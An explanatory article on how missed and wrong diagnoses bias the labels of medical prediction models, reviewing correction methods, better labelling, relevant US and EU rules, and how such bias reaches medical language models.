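Most of these experiments mislabel a random selection of a group's positive cases, so every kind of ill patient keeps some correct labels. Real missed cases can share a symptom, like the heart attacks with jaw pain in the earlier example, so random errors can understate the damage from real diagnostic errors. Stanley and colleagues' experiment is somewhat more realistic because it changes only the labels of patients with a borderline grade, but it still chooses among those patients at random.

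Experiments can also flip more labels than is realistic. Flipping 80% or 100% of a group's positive labels can help reveal a mechanism, but it far exceeds most of the differences that clinical studies have found. In the US stroke study, for example, doctors probably missed about 1% of cases. Flipping 20% or 30% is more plausible for undiagnosed chronic disease, though fairness depends on how much the undiagnosed share differs between groups.

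The label flips in the experiments on medical images also only remove diagnoses. None of these experiments adds false diagnoses to one group, as happens when clinicians wrongly diagnose schizophrenia in Black patients. Flipping a label also leaves the rest of the record unchanged, whereas a patient whose disease was missed may also lack the test results, prescriptions and follow-up visits that a model would use as inputs.

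Finally, the "clean" labels are only the ones that the researchers didn't change. Jones and colleagues used the Boston chest X-rays, whose "no finding" labels were often wrong in the radiologist's check described earlier. These original errors affect both the biased and the unbiased model, so comparing the two can show only the damage done by the added errors.

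## What extra information allows a statistical correction?

Features and recorded diagnoses alone don't reveal the errors in biased labels, so a developer correcting them without collecting new labels has to add a fact or an assumption about how the errors arose. Researchers have tried adding error rates, disease prevalence, records of who was tested, and the stage at which doctors found the disease.

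### Error rates for each group

Suppose a developer knows a group's detection rate *d* and the share *f* of healthy patients who wrongly receive the diagnosis. Rearranging the earlier formula for the recorded rate then gives

true risk = (recorded rate − *f*) ÷ (*d* − *f*)

Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, build this correction into the loss function. They replace the loss on each recorded label with a combination of the losses for "ill" and "healthy", chosen so that the errors cancel out on average. When doctors only miss cases, the loss for a patient without a diagnosis stays the same, and the loss for a recorded case becomes

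corrected loss = (loss if ill − (1 − *d*) × loss if healthy) ÷ *d*

If doctors find half the cases, the correction counts each recorded case as two ill patients and subtracts one patient from the apparently healthy group. In the earlier example, 90 of 100 patients with typical symptoms were ill, and doctors recorded 45 of them. The correction counts those 45 as 90 ill patients and subtracts 45 from the 55 apparently healthy patients, which leaves 10. The estimated risk is then 90%, which is correct. Reweighting gave 65% because it added weight to the recorded cases without subtracting the false negatives from the healthy group.

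The correction assumes that *d* is the same for every kind of patient in the group. In the example with jaw pain, doctors also found half of group B's cases, but all the missed patients had jaw pain. The correction would double the estimated risk for patients with chest pain from the correct 40% to 80% and leave the estimate for patients with jaw pain at zero.

The researchers tested their method on data about income, credit, law students and criminal defendants, after randomly reversing labels at a different rate in each group. They also required true-positive and false-positive rates to be equal across groups. In the census data on income, a model trained on the altered labels had a gap of 8.4 percentage points between the sexes in at least one of these rates. The corrected loss reduced the gap to 1.5 points and raised accuracy from 76% to 81%.

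In the German credit data, which cover only 1,000 people, the gap rose from 2.7 to 11.8 points. The researchers had reversed 55% of the men's positive labels and 35% of their negative ones, so *d* − *f* was only 0.1, and dividing by 0.1 magnifies chance variation tenfold. A second version of the loss, which needs only the difference *d* − *f*, brought the gap to zero, but the resulting model was 70% accurate, about what a model could achieve by calling everyone a good credit risk.

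Wang, Liu and Levy also estimated the error rates from the labels. They trained a first model on the recorded labels and counted a negative label as a probable error if the model scored that person as high as a typical positive case. These estimates often worked about as well as the true rates, but the label errors were random. If doctors had missed nearly all heart attacks in women like Ruth, this method would overlook those errors for the same reason massaging does.

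Correcting labels that are already right can do harm. Applying the estimated correction to the census data without adding any label errors reduced accuracy from 84% to 77% and widened the gap from 0.5 to 3.5 points.

Equal opportunity, which requires equal true-positive rates across groups, can recover the right classifier when doctors miss cases at random. The same paper shows that it can make a model worse for everyone when some recorded cases are really healthy, because a good model will seem to miss those cases. The researchers reversed 30% of women's labels in both directions and imposed the constraint. Accuracy fell from 92% to 88% for women and from 80% to 73% for men, whose labels were correct.

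Their formula for correcting true-positive rates is less convincing than the corrected loss. It changes the rate even when doctors miss cases only at random, although the rate measured on recorded cases is then already correct.

### An assumed form for the bias

Jiang and Nachum assume that the true labels meet a fairness requirement and that the bias multiplies a group's odds of being recorded as cases by a constant, so they don't need error rates. Their algorithm gives recorded cases in the group a weight of e^λ ÷ (1 + e^λ) and the group's other members a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + e^λ). It starts with λ = 0, which makes the weights equal, and raises λ as long as the model flags the group too seldom. They prefer weights to new labels partly because a court might regard changed labels as falsified data.

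In their tests on five standard data sets, none of them medical, the results depended heavily on the fairness requirement. Requiring equal rates raised the error from 14.2% to 16.5% in the census data and from 11.6% to 30.1% in data on crime in US communities. Because these errors are measured against the recorded labels, a rise could mean that the method removed bias or that it erased a real difference between groups.

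Equal opportunity is harder to use as the requirement because it depends on the true labels, which the developer doesn't have. The algorithm has to approximate it using only each patient's group and recorded label.

### A known prevalence

Developers may know from surveys or disease registries how common a disease is. In world 1 of the earlier example, 400 of the 2,000 patients were ill, and in world 2, 300 were. Doctors recorded 300 cases in both. A developer who knows that 20% of all patients are ill can therefore rule out world 2. But the developer can't tell from the total which group the 100 missing cases belong to, and so also needs the disease rate in each group or a further assumption.

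*Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2023) combines a known prevalence with an assumption about how doctors choose whom to test. In its model, a patient's risk depends on recorded features and unrecorded ones, such as how ill the patient looks. The chance of being tested depends on that risk and on other factors, such as screening policy or poor access to care. The developer must name some features that affect testing only through risk. Height might be one such feature for a cancer test, if tall and short women with the same risk are equally likely to be tested.

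The researchers applied this model to 54,746 women in UK Biobank aged 45 or under. Over the next ten years, 51% of them had a mammogram, and about 3% of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer. National statistics suggested a rate of 2% among all the women. Together, these rates imply a risk of about 1% among women who had no mammogram.

Without the known prevalence of 2%, the model estimated that breast cancer risk first rises with age and then falls, which contradicts medical evidence. The UK invites women aged 50 to 70 for screening, so younger women who have a mammogram tend to be at unusually high risk. The model wrongly generalized from them to untested women of the same age. Adding the prevalence produced a more plausible trend.

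Some of the untested women came to a later visit, which allowed a partial check. Among the fifth with the highest estimated risk, 4.1% had received a breast cancer diagnosis during follow-up, compared with 1.6% of the fifth with the lowest. The AUC was 0.63, similar to that of established models using comparable information. This supports the ranking of untested women but gives little evidence on whether their average risk is 1%.

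That average is sensitive to the assumed prevalence. If the true prevalence among all the women were 2.5%, the risk among untested women would be about 2%, or twice as high. Statistics based on diagnosed cancers would also be too low if doctors never found some cancers.

A wrong assumption about testing can be worse. Balachandar and colleagues allowed race, deprivation, genetic risk and age to affect testing for reasons other than risk. A developer of a heart attack model might not think to do the same for jaw pain. The model would then treat infrequent testing of women like Ruth as evidence of low risk.

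### Records of who was tested

Hospital records usually show whether a patient had a test, so a developer can distinguish a negative result from a missing one. Chang and Wiens use this in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Fit a model of disease risk to the tested patients.
2. Fit a second model that predicts each patient's chance of getting a test from their features and group.
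3. Give each untested patient the predicted risk as a provisional label, such as "40% ill". Tested patients keep their results.
4. Refit the risk model to everyone, with a penalty if predicted risk multiplied by the predicted chance of a test doesn't fit the recorded diagnosis.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the predictions settle.

This is a form of expectation–maximization, a standard way to fit a model when some values are missing. The penalty lowers predictions for untested patients, especially those who were likely to be tested. With a provisional label of 40%, one refit would lower the prediction to about 30% for a patient who had a 90% chance of being tested, but only to 39% for a patient who had a 10% chance. Undertested patients therefore move up in the ranking. The researchers evaluated only the ranking, so the results don't show whether the predicted risks are accurate.

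The method assumes that tests are always right and that the recorded features account for both the disease and the decision to test, except that group can also influence testing. It also assumes that the same features mean the same risk in every group. This assumption fails if jaw pain is a stronger sign of heart attack in women than in men. And if no woman with jaw pain was ever tested, the algorithm can only extrapolate from other patients.

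The researchers first simulated 20,000 patients for training, varying how the disease depended on the features. In their main setting, a quarter of the patients were tested, and the group with less disease was tested twice as often. A model that counted untested patients as healthy had a median AUC of 0.657, which the algorithm raised to 0.787. Training on tested patients alone gave a higher median of 0.815, but its AUC fell to 0.623 in the worst case, compared with 0.768 for the algorithm.

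The fairness measure was the area between the two groups' ROC curves, which plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The largest such gap was 0.060 with the algorithm and 0.083 with training on tested patients alone. Every method left large gaps when very few patients were tested, while training on tested patients alone was sufficient when most were.

For a more realistic test, Chang and Wiens predicted sepsis using data from 5,301 Black and white patients in MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston hospital records. About 90% of these patients had a blood culture, so the researchers treated the labels as correct and then simulated undertesting. The algorithm reached a median AUC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on the original labels and above the 0.593 of the next-best method.

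The fairness results were mixed. The algorithm's median gap was 0.105, and three of the eight other methods had smaller gaps. One of those three had an AUC of 0.342, which is worse than guessing. Many methods, including the algorithm, had a smaller gap than the model trained on the original labels, so a small gap is not evidence that a method has recovered the right labels.

### Test history and stage at diagnosis

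Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues developed the most detailed correction, for diseases that get steadily worse. It relies on doctors usually finding disease later in groups they test less often. If a group has less disease, it will have fewer diagnoses, but the share made at an early stage should be the same as in other groups.

Their method uses a hidden Markov model, which describes something that changes over time but can be observed only indirectly. Here, the hidden part is the patient's disease stage (none, early or late). In each period, a patient may move to the next stage, with a probability that depends on the current stage but not on the earlier course of the disease. For each period, the records show a negative test, an early-stage or late-stage diagnosis, or no test at all.

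The fitting algorithm estimates how often people fall ill, how fast early disease becomes late disease, and how often doctors test people at each stage. It chooses the values that make the recorded histories most probable. In each period of the researchers' simulation, early disease had a 10% chance of becoming late, and doctors tested 10% of people with early disease in the reference group but only 5% in the undertested group. Given enough time, they would find about 53% of the reference group's cases early, but only 34% of the other group's. The model uses such differences in the share of cases found early to distinguish undertesting from a lower risk of disease.

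The researchers then change some labels. For each undertested patient without a diagnosis, the model estimates the probability that doctors would have diagnosed the disease by the end of the study if they had tested this patient as often as the reference group. The researchers adjust these probabilities so that the group's total is right, then use them to randomly assign each of these patients a positive or negative label. They leave existing diagnoses unchanged and train an ordinary prediction model on the new labels.

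The corrected label estimates who would have received a diagnosis under better testing, which is not quite the same as who has the disease. If doctors also miss many cases in the reference group, the final model will still underestimate risk for everyone.

The researchers measured success by the observed-to-expected ratio, the number of cases that occur divided by the number a model predicts. A ratio above 1 means the model predicts too few. They ran 200 simulations, each with 50,000 patients over ten periods and a fifth of the patients in the undertested group. According to the abstract, the ratio for that group was 1.34 with ordinary training and 1.02 with the correction (the detailed results give 1.01). The AUC was 0.70 either way, so the correction fixed the size of the predicted risks but didn't improve how the model ranked patients within the group.

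They also broke some of their assumptions on purpose. The table gives the ratio for the undertested group.

| Simulated situation | Ordinary training | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 1.34 | 1.01 |
| Tests miss 10% of early and 5% of late disease | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Disease worsens faster in the undertested group (13% instead of 10% per period) | 1.28 | 0.90 |
| Some patients already have undiagnosed disease at the start | 1.25 | 1.01 |

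Inaccurate tests caused the most trouble. The model treats a negative test as proof that the patient was healthy at that time. If the test was wrong and doctors find late disease soon afterwards, the disease seems to have developed very quickly. The model estimated a 65% chance of early disease becoming late in one period, when the true chance was 10%.

The method overcorrected when the disease progressed at different rates in different groups. Late diagnoses can result from infrequent testing or from a fast-moving disease, but the method attributes any difference between groups to testing. If progression rates differed more than they did in the simulation, the corrected predictions could be worse than the original ones.

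The real example used UK Biobank participants with linked records from general practice. Of 123,460 people without diagnosed kidney disease at the start, 3,524 received a diagnosis within five years. The model's estimated average time from early to late disease was four years. In any six months, doctors tested about 2.5% of people with no disease or early disease, but 58% of those with late disease.

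The main comparison is between people with and without diabetes rather than between demographic groups. The ratio fell from 1.55 to 1.01 for people without diabetes and from 1.13 to 1.01 for those with it. Demographic differences in testing were smaller. Women's odds of being tested were 0.69 times men's, and non-white people's odds were 1.49 times white people's. Ordinary training therefore underestimated risk more for white people (ratio 1.53) than for non-white people (1.30).

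These ratios are weaker evidence than the simulated ones. The "observed" cases include diagnoses that the hidden Markov model itself imputed, so a ratio of 1.01 mainly shows that the prediction model reproduces the imputed labels. The ratio could be close to 1 even if those labels were wrong. The estimates of how fast kidney disease progresses and how many cases go undiagnosed agree with earlier studies, which gives the imputation some outside support.

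The assumption that tests are accurate is also doubtful here. The researchers counted a normal urine test as proof that a person had no kidney disease, but doctors can diagnose the disease from a blood test alone. The simulations suggest that the correction works least well in this situation.

The method suits slow diseases with a recorded stage, such as kidney disease and perhaps some cancers. It would not help with Ruth's heart attack, which is sudden and has no early stage for a doctor to find. It also can't correct the overdiagnosis of schizophrenia, since it treats every positive diagnosis as correct.

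### Race as an input

Developers can also add a patient's race to a model's inputs. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied a case where this helps. They predicted colorectal cancer partly from family history, which is recorded less reliably for Black participants. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* found that the availability and detail of recorded family history also varied by sex, race and ethnicity, and language among 522,105 primary care patients.

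Suppose a fifth of Black people and a fifth of white people have a family history of the cancer. Their risk is 6%, and everyone else's is 2%. If the records include family history for every white person who has one, white people with no recorded family history have a risk of 2%. If the records omit it for half of the Black people who have one, Black people with no recorded family history have an average risk of 2.4%. A model that doesn't use race predicts the same risk for both of these groups, while a model that uses race can learn the difference.

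Zink and colleagues analysed 77,836 adults from the Southern Community Cohort Study. Adding race improved the predictions and increased the share of Black participants among those predicted to be at high risk.

In this example, the poor data are in an input, and the model learns to compensate for them from the cancer diagnoses. If doctors also missed more cancers in Black people, the labels would not show the additional risk. Race would then help the model predict who gets a diagnosis, as it did in the US diabetes survey. Leaving out group membership does not reliably correct biased labels either. In the simulation by Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues, it lowered the ratio for the undertested group only from 1.34 to 1.30.

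Many people object to using race even where it improves accuracy. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* describes the concerns that using race makes a social category look like a biological cause and that doctors may treat patients according to their group's average. The opposing concern is that leaving race out makes predictions less accurate for everyone and may especially disadvantage minority patients.

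According to *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026), at least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity. By May 2026, medical societies had removed race from formulas for lung function, kidney function, cardiovascular risk and vaginal birth after a caesarean. The paper notes that adding or removing race can reduce bias, depending on the use.

A race adjustment can itself create biased labels. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* explains that the old kidney formula raised estimated kidney function for Black patients by about 16%, which delayed diagnosis and access to transplants. A value below 60 can lead to a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease, so a Black patient whose value was raised from 55 to about 64 might have gone undiagnosed. A model trained on those diagnoses can learn to underestimate the risk of similar patients, even if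 race is not one of its inputs.

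## When do better labels solve the problem?

A statistical correction depends on assumptions about how doctors missed cases. Developers can avoid many of these assumptions by replacing the recorded diagnosis with a better label. They can have experts review the cases again, give patients a definitive test, track their outcomes, or ask them how they feel. The inputs and the training method can stay the same, as they did when researchers replaced cost as the label in the care-management algorithm.

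A new label removes the bias only if it is unbiased. Even one unbiased label can be enough to show that a model is unfair. Suppose patients from two groups have the same predicted risk but different rates of the new label. Mhasawade and colleagues show that if the label is unbiased and is a consequence of the disease, the groups must also differ in the share of these patients who are ill. Equal rates are less informative, because a noisy label can hide a real difference. When an old and a new label disagree, we can't tell from that alone which of them is biased.

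### Asking experts again

Re-annotation works best when the evidence is in the file but was misread. If software extracted the wrong diagnosis from a radiology report, a radiologist who reads the report can correct it. If the original radiologist overlooked something in the image, the radiologist re-annotating the case needs the image too.

Experts reviewing Ruth's file would find neither an ECG nor a troponin result. They could say that a heart attack was possible and that the doctor should have tested for it, but not that she had one.

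Experts may also share the bias of the doctors they are checking. Adding more experts reduces only the errors they make independently. If three experts each miss a different, random 20% of cases, a majority vote misses about 10%. If all three miss the same 20% because the symptoms are atypical, the vote still misses 20%, and the experts agree perfectly.

Hiding the patient's group from the experts can help, as it did in the Cincinnati study of schizophrenia diagnoses. But producing labels this way takes a lot of work, and the psychiatrists in that study could judge only the answers to an interviewer's questions. In other diseases, hiding the group would remove information that experts need, such as the patient's sex when they interpret a troponin result.

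Most psychiatric diagnoses have no independent test, so researchers can compare the blinded experts only with other clinicians. Blinding the experts in Cincinnati removed one likely source of bias, but nobody can measure how much error remained.

### Testing a random sample

A test given to everyone doesn't depend on whether a doctor suspects disease. UK Biobank and the US health survey both used blood tests this way, so researchers could find diabetes that doctors had missed. Few hospitals can afford to test everyone, but testing a random sample from each group is enough to estimate the group's detection rate.

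The sample has to be larger than it might seem, because only its ill members provide information about the detection rate. If *p* is the base rate and *d* the detection rate, the number of people to test is

*n* = 1.96² × *d*(1 − *d*) ÷ (*h*² × *p*)

where *h* is the margin of error with 95% confidence. The table assumes that doctors have found 60% of the cases and that the test is always right.

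| Base rate in the group | People to test for ±10 points | People to test for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 465 | 1,845 |
| 10% | 930 | 3,690 |
| 1% | 9,300 | 36,900 |

Each group needs a sample of this size. The survey that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used covers 18,000 people, and roughly one American in ten has type 2 diabetes. A group that made up a tenth of the sample would include about 180 people with diabetes, which gives a margin of about 7 points.

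If doctors rarely diagnose healthy people as ill, researchers can run fewer tests by testing only people without a diagnosis. Suppose 10% of a large group are ill and 6% have a correct diagnosis on record. The only unknown is how many of the remaining 94% are ill. Testing about 2,000 of them gives a margin of error of 5 points for the share of ill people who have been diagnosed. Sampling the whole group would take 3,690 tests for the same margin.

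Small differences between groups are still impractical to detect. If doctors missed 1.0% of strokes in one group and 1.3% in another, a study would need about 9,700 strokes in each group for even a 50% chance of a statistically significant result. An overall detection rate also doesn't show which patients doctors miss. To estimate the rate for women with jaw pain, researchers would need a sample of those women as large as the one used for the overall rate.

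Comparing two models can take far fewer tests. In the earlier example, 20% of group B were ill, and the model that matched the records missed half of them. A random sample of 100 patients from that group would include about 20 who were ill. The perfect model would flag all 20 and the record-matching model only about 10, so a sample much too small for training would be enough to choose between them.

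All these calculations assume that people agree to take the test. If people who avoid doctors also refuse it, the sample will understate how much disease doctors have missed.

### When the test itself is biased

Testing everyone doesn't help if the test is less accurate for one group. A pulse oximeter, a finger clip that uses light to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries, tends to overestimate oxygen in people with darker skin. Sjoding and colleagues reported in 2020 that when the device showed an oxygen level of 92% to 96%, a blood sample showed less than 88% in about 12% of Black patients' readings and 4% of white patients'. A label of "low oxygen" based on the oximeter would therefore miss more Black patients even if nurses measured everyone equally often. An arterial blood sample gives a better label, but doctors order it for only some patients, which brings back the problem of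 undertesting.

Sometimes the bias comes from the formula that interprets a measurement. Older formulas for lung tests set the expected volume for Black patients about 10% to 15% lower than for white patients of the same age, sex and height. Suppose the expected volume is 4.0 litres for a white patient and 3.4 for a Black patient, and each breathes out 3.0 litres. The white patient's result is 75% of the expected volume and the Black patient's is 88%. With a cut-off of 80%, only the white patient's result is classed as abnormal.

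Developers can recalculate such labels if the hospital kept the measured lung volume in litres, but not if it stored only the word "normal". They still have to decide what volume to expect. If average volumes differ because of pollution or poverty, adjusting for race hides harm to the lungs. If part of the difference is harmless, removing the adjustment will label some healthy people as ill.

### Learning from patients' pain

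A scale can also be biased even when doctors apply it correctly. Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee, a disease that damages the joint, from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. Researchers developed this scale decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. One explanation is that factors outside the knee, such as stress, worsen the pain. Another is that the grade misses damage inside the knee. Surgery or physical therapy might help in the second case but would do little about stress.

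Pierson and colleagues (2021, *Nature Medicine*) investigated this by changing the label. They used X-rays of 4,172 people with knee osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. The participants came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study that examined them repeatedly over several years. At each visit they answered questions about pain in each knee, for example when straightening it. The answers give a score from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain.

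The researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 observations, each covering one knee at one visit, from 2,877 patients. They trained it mainly to predict the patient's pain score from the X-ray alone. They also trained it to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features the radiologists had recorded, to steer it towards medically relevant parts of the image. They then tested it on 11,320 observations from the other 1,295 patients, 16% of whom were Black.

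In the test data, Black patients' scores were on average 10.6 points worse than those of other patients, nearly all of whom were white. To find out how much of this gap a measure of severity explained, the researchers fitted

pain score = *a* + *b* × severity + *c* × group

Here *c* is the gap that remains between patients with equally severe disease. It was 9.7 points when severity was measured by the radiologist's grade and 6.1 points when it was measured by the network's prediction. The grade explained 9% of the total gap (95% confidence interval 3–16%), and the network's prediction explained 43% (33–56%). The researchers made the same comparison by income and education.

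| Patients compared with the rest | Gap in pain score | Explained by radiologist's grade | Explained by network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 10.6 points | 9% | 43% |
| Income under $50,000 | 4.2 points | 16% | 32% |
| No college degree | 5.3 points | 8% | 30% |

The X-rays thus contained information about Black patients' pain that the standard grade left out. This doesn't mean the radiologists were careless. When the researchers trained a similar network to predict the grade, it explained 87% of the variation in grades. A developer who had accepted the grade as ground truth would have had a model that predicted the grade accurately but missed the same information about pain.

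Several checks suggest that the network did more than recognize Black patients' X-rays and predict more pain for them. It predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial, income and education group. Its predictions also remained strongly related to pain after adjustment for race, income and education. Among patients with equal pain at the start, those for whom the network predicted more pain were more likely to be in severe pain at later visits.

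The most useful check was a network trained without any Black patients, which could not have learned to associate being Black with pain. It explained about a fifth of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large sets that included Black patients explained, on average, 4.9 times as much as the grade. Pierson and colleagues concluded that the diversity of the training data contributed to the result, so a better label and a representative sample both mattered.

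Networks can also use traces that the X-ray equipment leaves in images. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (2024), a paper on the same X-ray collection, reports that a network could identify the clinical centre with more than 95% accuracy. In a study led by researchers at Dartmouth Health, models even predicted from these knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Pierson and colleagues had checked for this problem by training on four of the five recruitment sites and testing on the fifth. Averaged over the five sites, the network explained 31% of the racial gap and the grade 7%. The network's advantage over the grade was smaller than in the main analysis, but equipment at familiar sites can't account for most of the advantage found there.

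The network still explained only 16% of the variation in pain between observations, compared with 10% for the grade, and the researchers could not determine which features it used. They called for tests in other populations. Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict the same kind of pain score from more than 50,000 X-rays, but those X-rays also came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative.

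The choice of measure could affect treatment. Pierson and colleagues counted knees as potentially eligible for replacement surgery if they had both severe pain and severe disease. Replacing the grade with the network's measure raised the eligible share of Black patients' knees from 11% to 22%, although the total number of knees with severe disease stayed the same. The researchers call this analysis speculative because they did not observe how surgeons decide or whether the additional patients would benefit.

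Pain is an imperfect label for knee damage. If stress makes the same damage more painful in one group, the pain score is biased as a measure of damage. Giving the network only the X-ray limits this problem, because it can't detect stress that leaves no trace in the image. The 57% of the racial gap that the network didn't explain could come from outside the knee or from damage the network missed.

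Patients' reports suit this problem because relieving pain is one of the main purposes of treatment. They are less useful for identifying which disease a patient has. Ruth accurately described nausea and an aching jaw, but the doctor still drew the wrong conclusion.

### Waiting for the outcome

Later events can reveal a disease that the doctor missed. If Ruth had returned within days with a heart attack that a troponin test confirmed, developers could have reconsidered the label for her first visit. Death records are useful because they are usually more complete than records of diagnoses, although the recorded cause of death is also someone's judgement.

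Outcomes also depend on treatment. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have equally severe heart attacks, and treatment lowers the risk of dying within a year from 20% to 10%. If doctors treat 90 of the men and 50 of the women, about 11 men and 15 women will die. A model trained on deaths will rate these heart attacks as more dangerous in women, even though the difference comes entirely from treatment.

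Good treatment can even make a condition look less dangerous than it is. Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 how a model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. Their risk was lower because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have denied such patients that care.

This problem is smaller among patients whom doctors sent home without a test or treatment, whose diagnoses are also the most doubtful. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used later cardiac events to judge whether doctors had been right not to test such patients. But a patient who never comes back may still have been ill, and for slow diseases, developers might have to wait many years for the label.

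### Changing how hospitals test

Hospitals can prevent some wrong labels with a uniform protocol, under which every patient who meets certain criteria gets the test, whatever the doctor suspects. The protocol can reduce label bias only if the criteria fit how the disease appears in every group. A rule to test everyone with chest pain applies equally to men and women, but Ruth would still have gone home without a test. She would have been tested if the rule had also covered jaw pain with nausea or sweating.

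The closest evidence for heart attack comes from the ten-hospital troponin trial described earlier, in which the new test and cut-offs identified heart muscle injury in many more women. But the trial changed how laboratories measured and interpreted troponin, not which patients were tested.

Near-universal testing can produce labels that researchers trust, as in the sepsis experiment by Chang and Wiens, but this doesn't show that a testing protocol would make a model fairer. To find out, researchers could introduce the protocol at some hospitals and not others, train models on each group's records, and test the models on patients with independently confirmed diagnoses.

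Wider testing also produces false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 low-risk patients are having a heart attack and the test is abnormal in 5% of the healthy ones, it will flag about 50 healthy patients along with the 10 ill ones. If doctors record all 60 as heart attacks, they will have replaced underdiagnosis with overdiagnosis.

A cheaper option is to test a random share of the patients whom doctors would otherwise send home untested. If 1% of these patients were having heart attacks, 1,000 tests would find only about 10, so several hospitals would have to pool their results to compare groups. But even a few tests would help prevent the feedback loop between low predicted risk and undertesting.

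Some improvements need no extra tests. Hospitals can record "not tested" separately from "negative" and keep the original measurement as well as its interpretation. They should also record when a protocol or cut-off changes. Otherwise, a model trained on records from before and after a change like the one in the troponin trial could treat better detection in women as a rise in heart attacks.

### What the law requires

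The EU's AI Act treats AI in many medical devices as high-risk. Article 10 covers how developers collect, label and clean their data, and requires data sets to be as free of errors as possible for their intended purpose. Developers must also look for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. According to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, the rules leave completely undefined how developers should do this in practice. As passed in 2024, the Act set August 2027 as the start date for these duties in medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it by up to a year.

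In the United States, the relevant rule is 45 CFR 92.210, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*. It prohibits health care organizations that receive federal funding from discriminating through such tools on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of these characteristics, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. In a letter, the Department of Health and Human Services explains that the rule doesn't prescribe particular steps for identifying the risk.

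The duty to identify tools therefore depends on a model's inputs, not its labels. It might not cover a chest X-ray model that receives only the image, even though such models can predict a patient's sex almost perfectly. The care-management algorithm used age and sex but not race, so a hospital would have had to examine it because of those inputs, not because of the racial bias in its label. The general ban on discrimination still applies to both models.

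The rule remains in force. In October 2025, a federal court struck down provisions on gender identity in the wider regulation. The Federal Register notice (2026) does not list 92.210 among them. In June 2026, HHS said it would continue to enforce the remaining protections, including those against discrimination based on race and age.

Enforcement may nevertheless become harder. In July 2026, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI, the civil rights law that covers race, colour and national origin in federally funded programs. Previously, an organization could break the rules with a practice that harmed one group more than another, even unintentionally. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination, but bias from misdiagnosis is usually unintentional. The rule on decision support tools rests on Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act.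 That section takes its protection against race discrimination from Title VI, so the change could affect how HHS applies the rule to biased labels.

The STANDING Together recommendations are voluntary and, according to Alluhaibi, focus on transparent documentation of data sets. For a diagnostic model, useful documentation would include who made each diagnosis, what evidence they had, and what share of each group had the confirming test.

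## Does the problem reach language models that give medical advice?

Patients and doctors also ask medical questions of large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers first train these models to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, then train them further on example answers and on ratings of the models' own answers. This training data isn't a table with a column of labels, but doctors' errors can enter it at both stages.

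### How misdiagnosis gets into the text

In the first stage, the next word serves as the label. Ruth's emergency note might read "58-year-old woman, nausea, sweating, jaw ache. Impression: indigestion." Training on this note adjusts the model's settings to make "indigestion" more probable after such a description. Hospitals keep most notes private, but case reports and textbooks also contain doctors' conclusions. If doctors seldom recognized a disease in one group, authors had fewer cases from that group to write about.

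Language models seem to learn a distorted picture of who has heart disease from their training text. Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025), in *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, asked two OpenAI models to invent patients with each of 15 heart and vascular conditions. Men made up 90% of GPT-4's heart failure patients, compared with about 50% of real ones. The newer GPT-4o was closer to reality overall, but 93% of its heart attack patients were men, compared with about 61% in US data. Missed diagnoses are only one possible cause, since people writing about these conditions may describe men by default.

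In the second stage, developers sometimes use clinicians' judgments directly as labels. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model, Mistral NeMo 12B, trained to reproduce the triage scores that staff at Bordeaux University Hospital had given emergency patients. The researchers then changed the patient's sex in 72,444 test records and left the medical content alone. On balance, the female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely to get the less urgent score. In Boston records the difference was 2.2 points. The researchers stress that these effects are small and concern what staff wrote down rather than what they did at the bedside.

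Retraining the model on records without any sign of the patient's sex removed the difference. But the model still learned from the same triage scores. If staff underestimate jaw pain and nausea in everyone, the retrained model will too, and this will harm women more if they have these symptoms more often.

A confirmed diagnosis is a better label than a triage score. *Large language models for acute coronary syndrome triage at first medical contact* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TriageMaster-70B, a model trained on the records of 316,245 patients at four Chinese hospitals, partly by rewarding answers that matched the clinical label. The model uses only the patient's account, medical history and vital signs. Among 16,428 people with chest pain, it recognized 95.3% of those whom cardiologists, using ECG and troponin results where appropriate, eventually diagnosed with acute coronary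 syndrome, compared with 91.0% for a panel of 20 cardiologists. But everyone in this test had chest pain, so it would have excluded Ruth, and the 95.3% figure combines men and women.

### What curating the text can change

Developers can filter the training text, add documents about a neglected group, or add copies of documents with the patient's sex or race changed. These steps correspond to dropping, reweighting and altering the rows of a table. They can help if the text contains openly prejudiced statements or too little about women.

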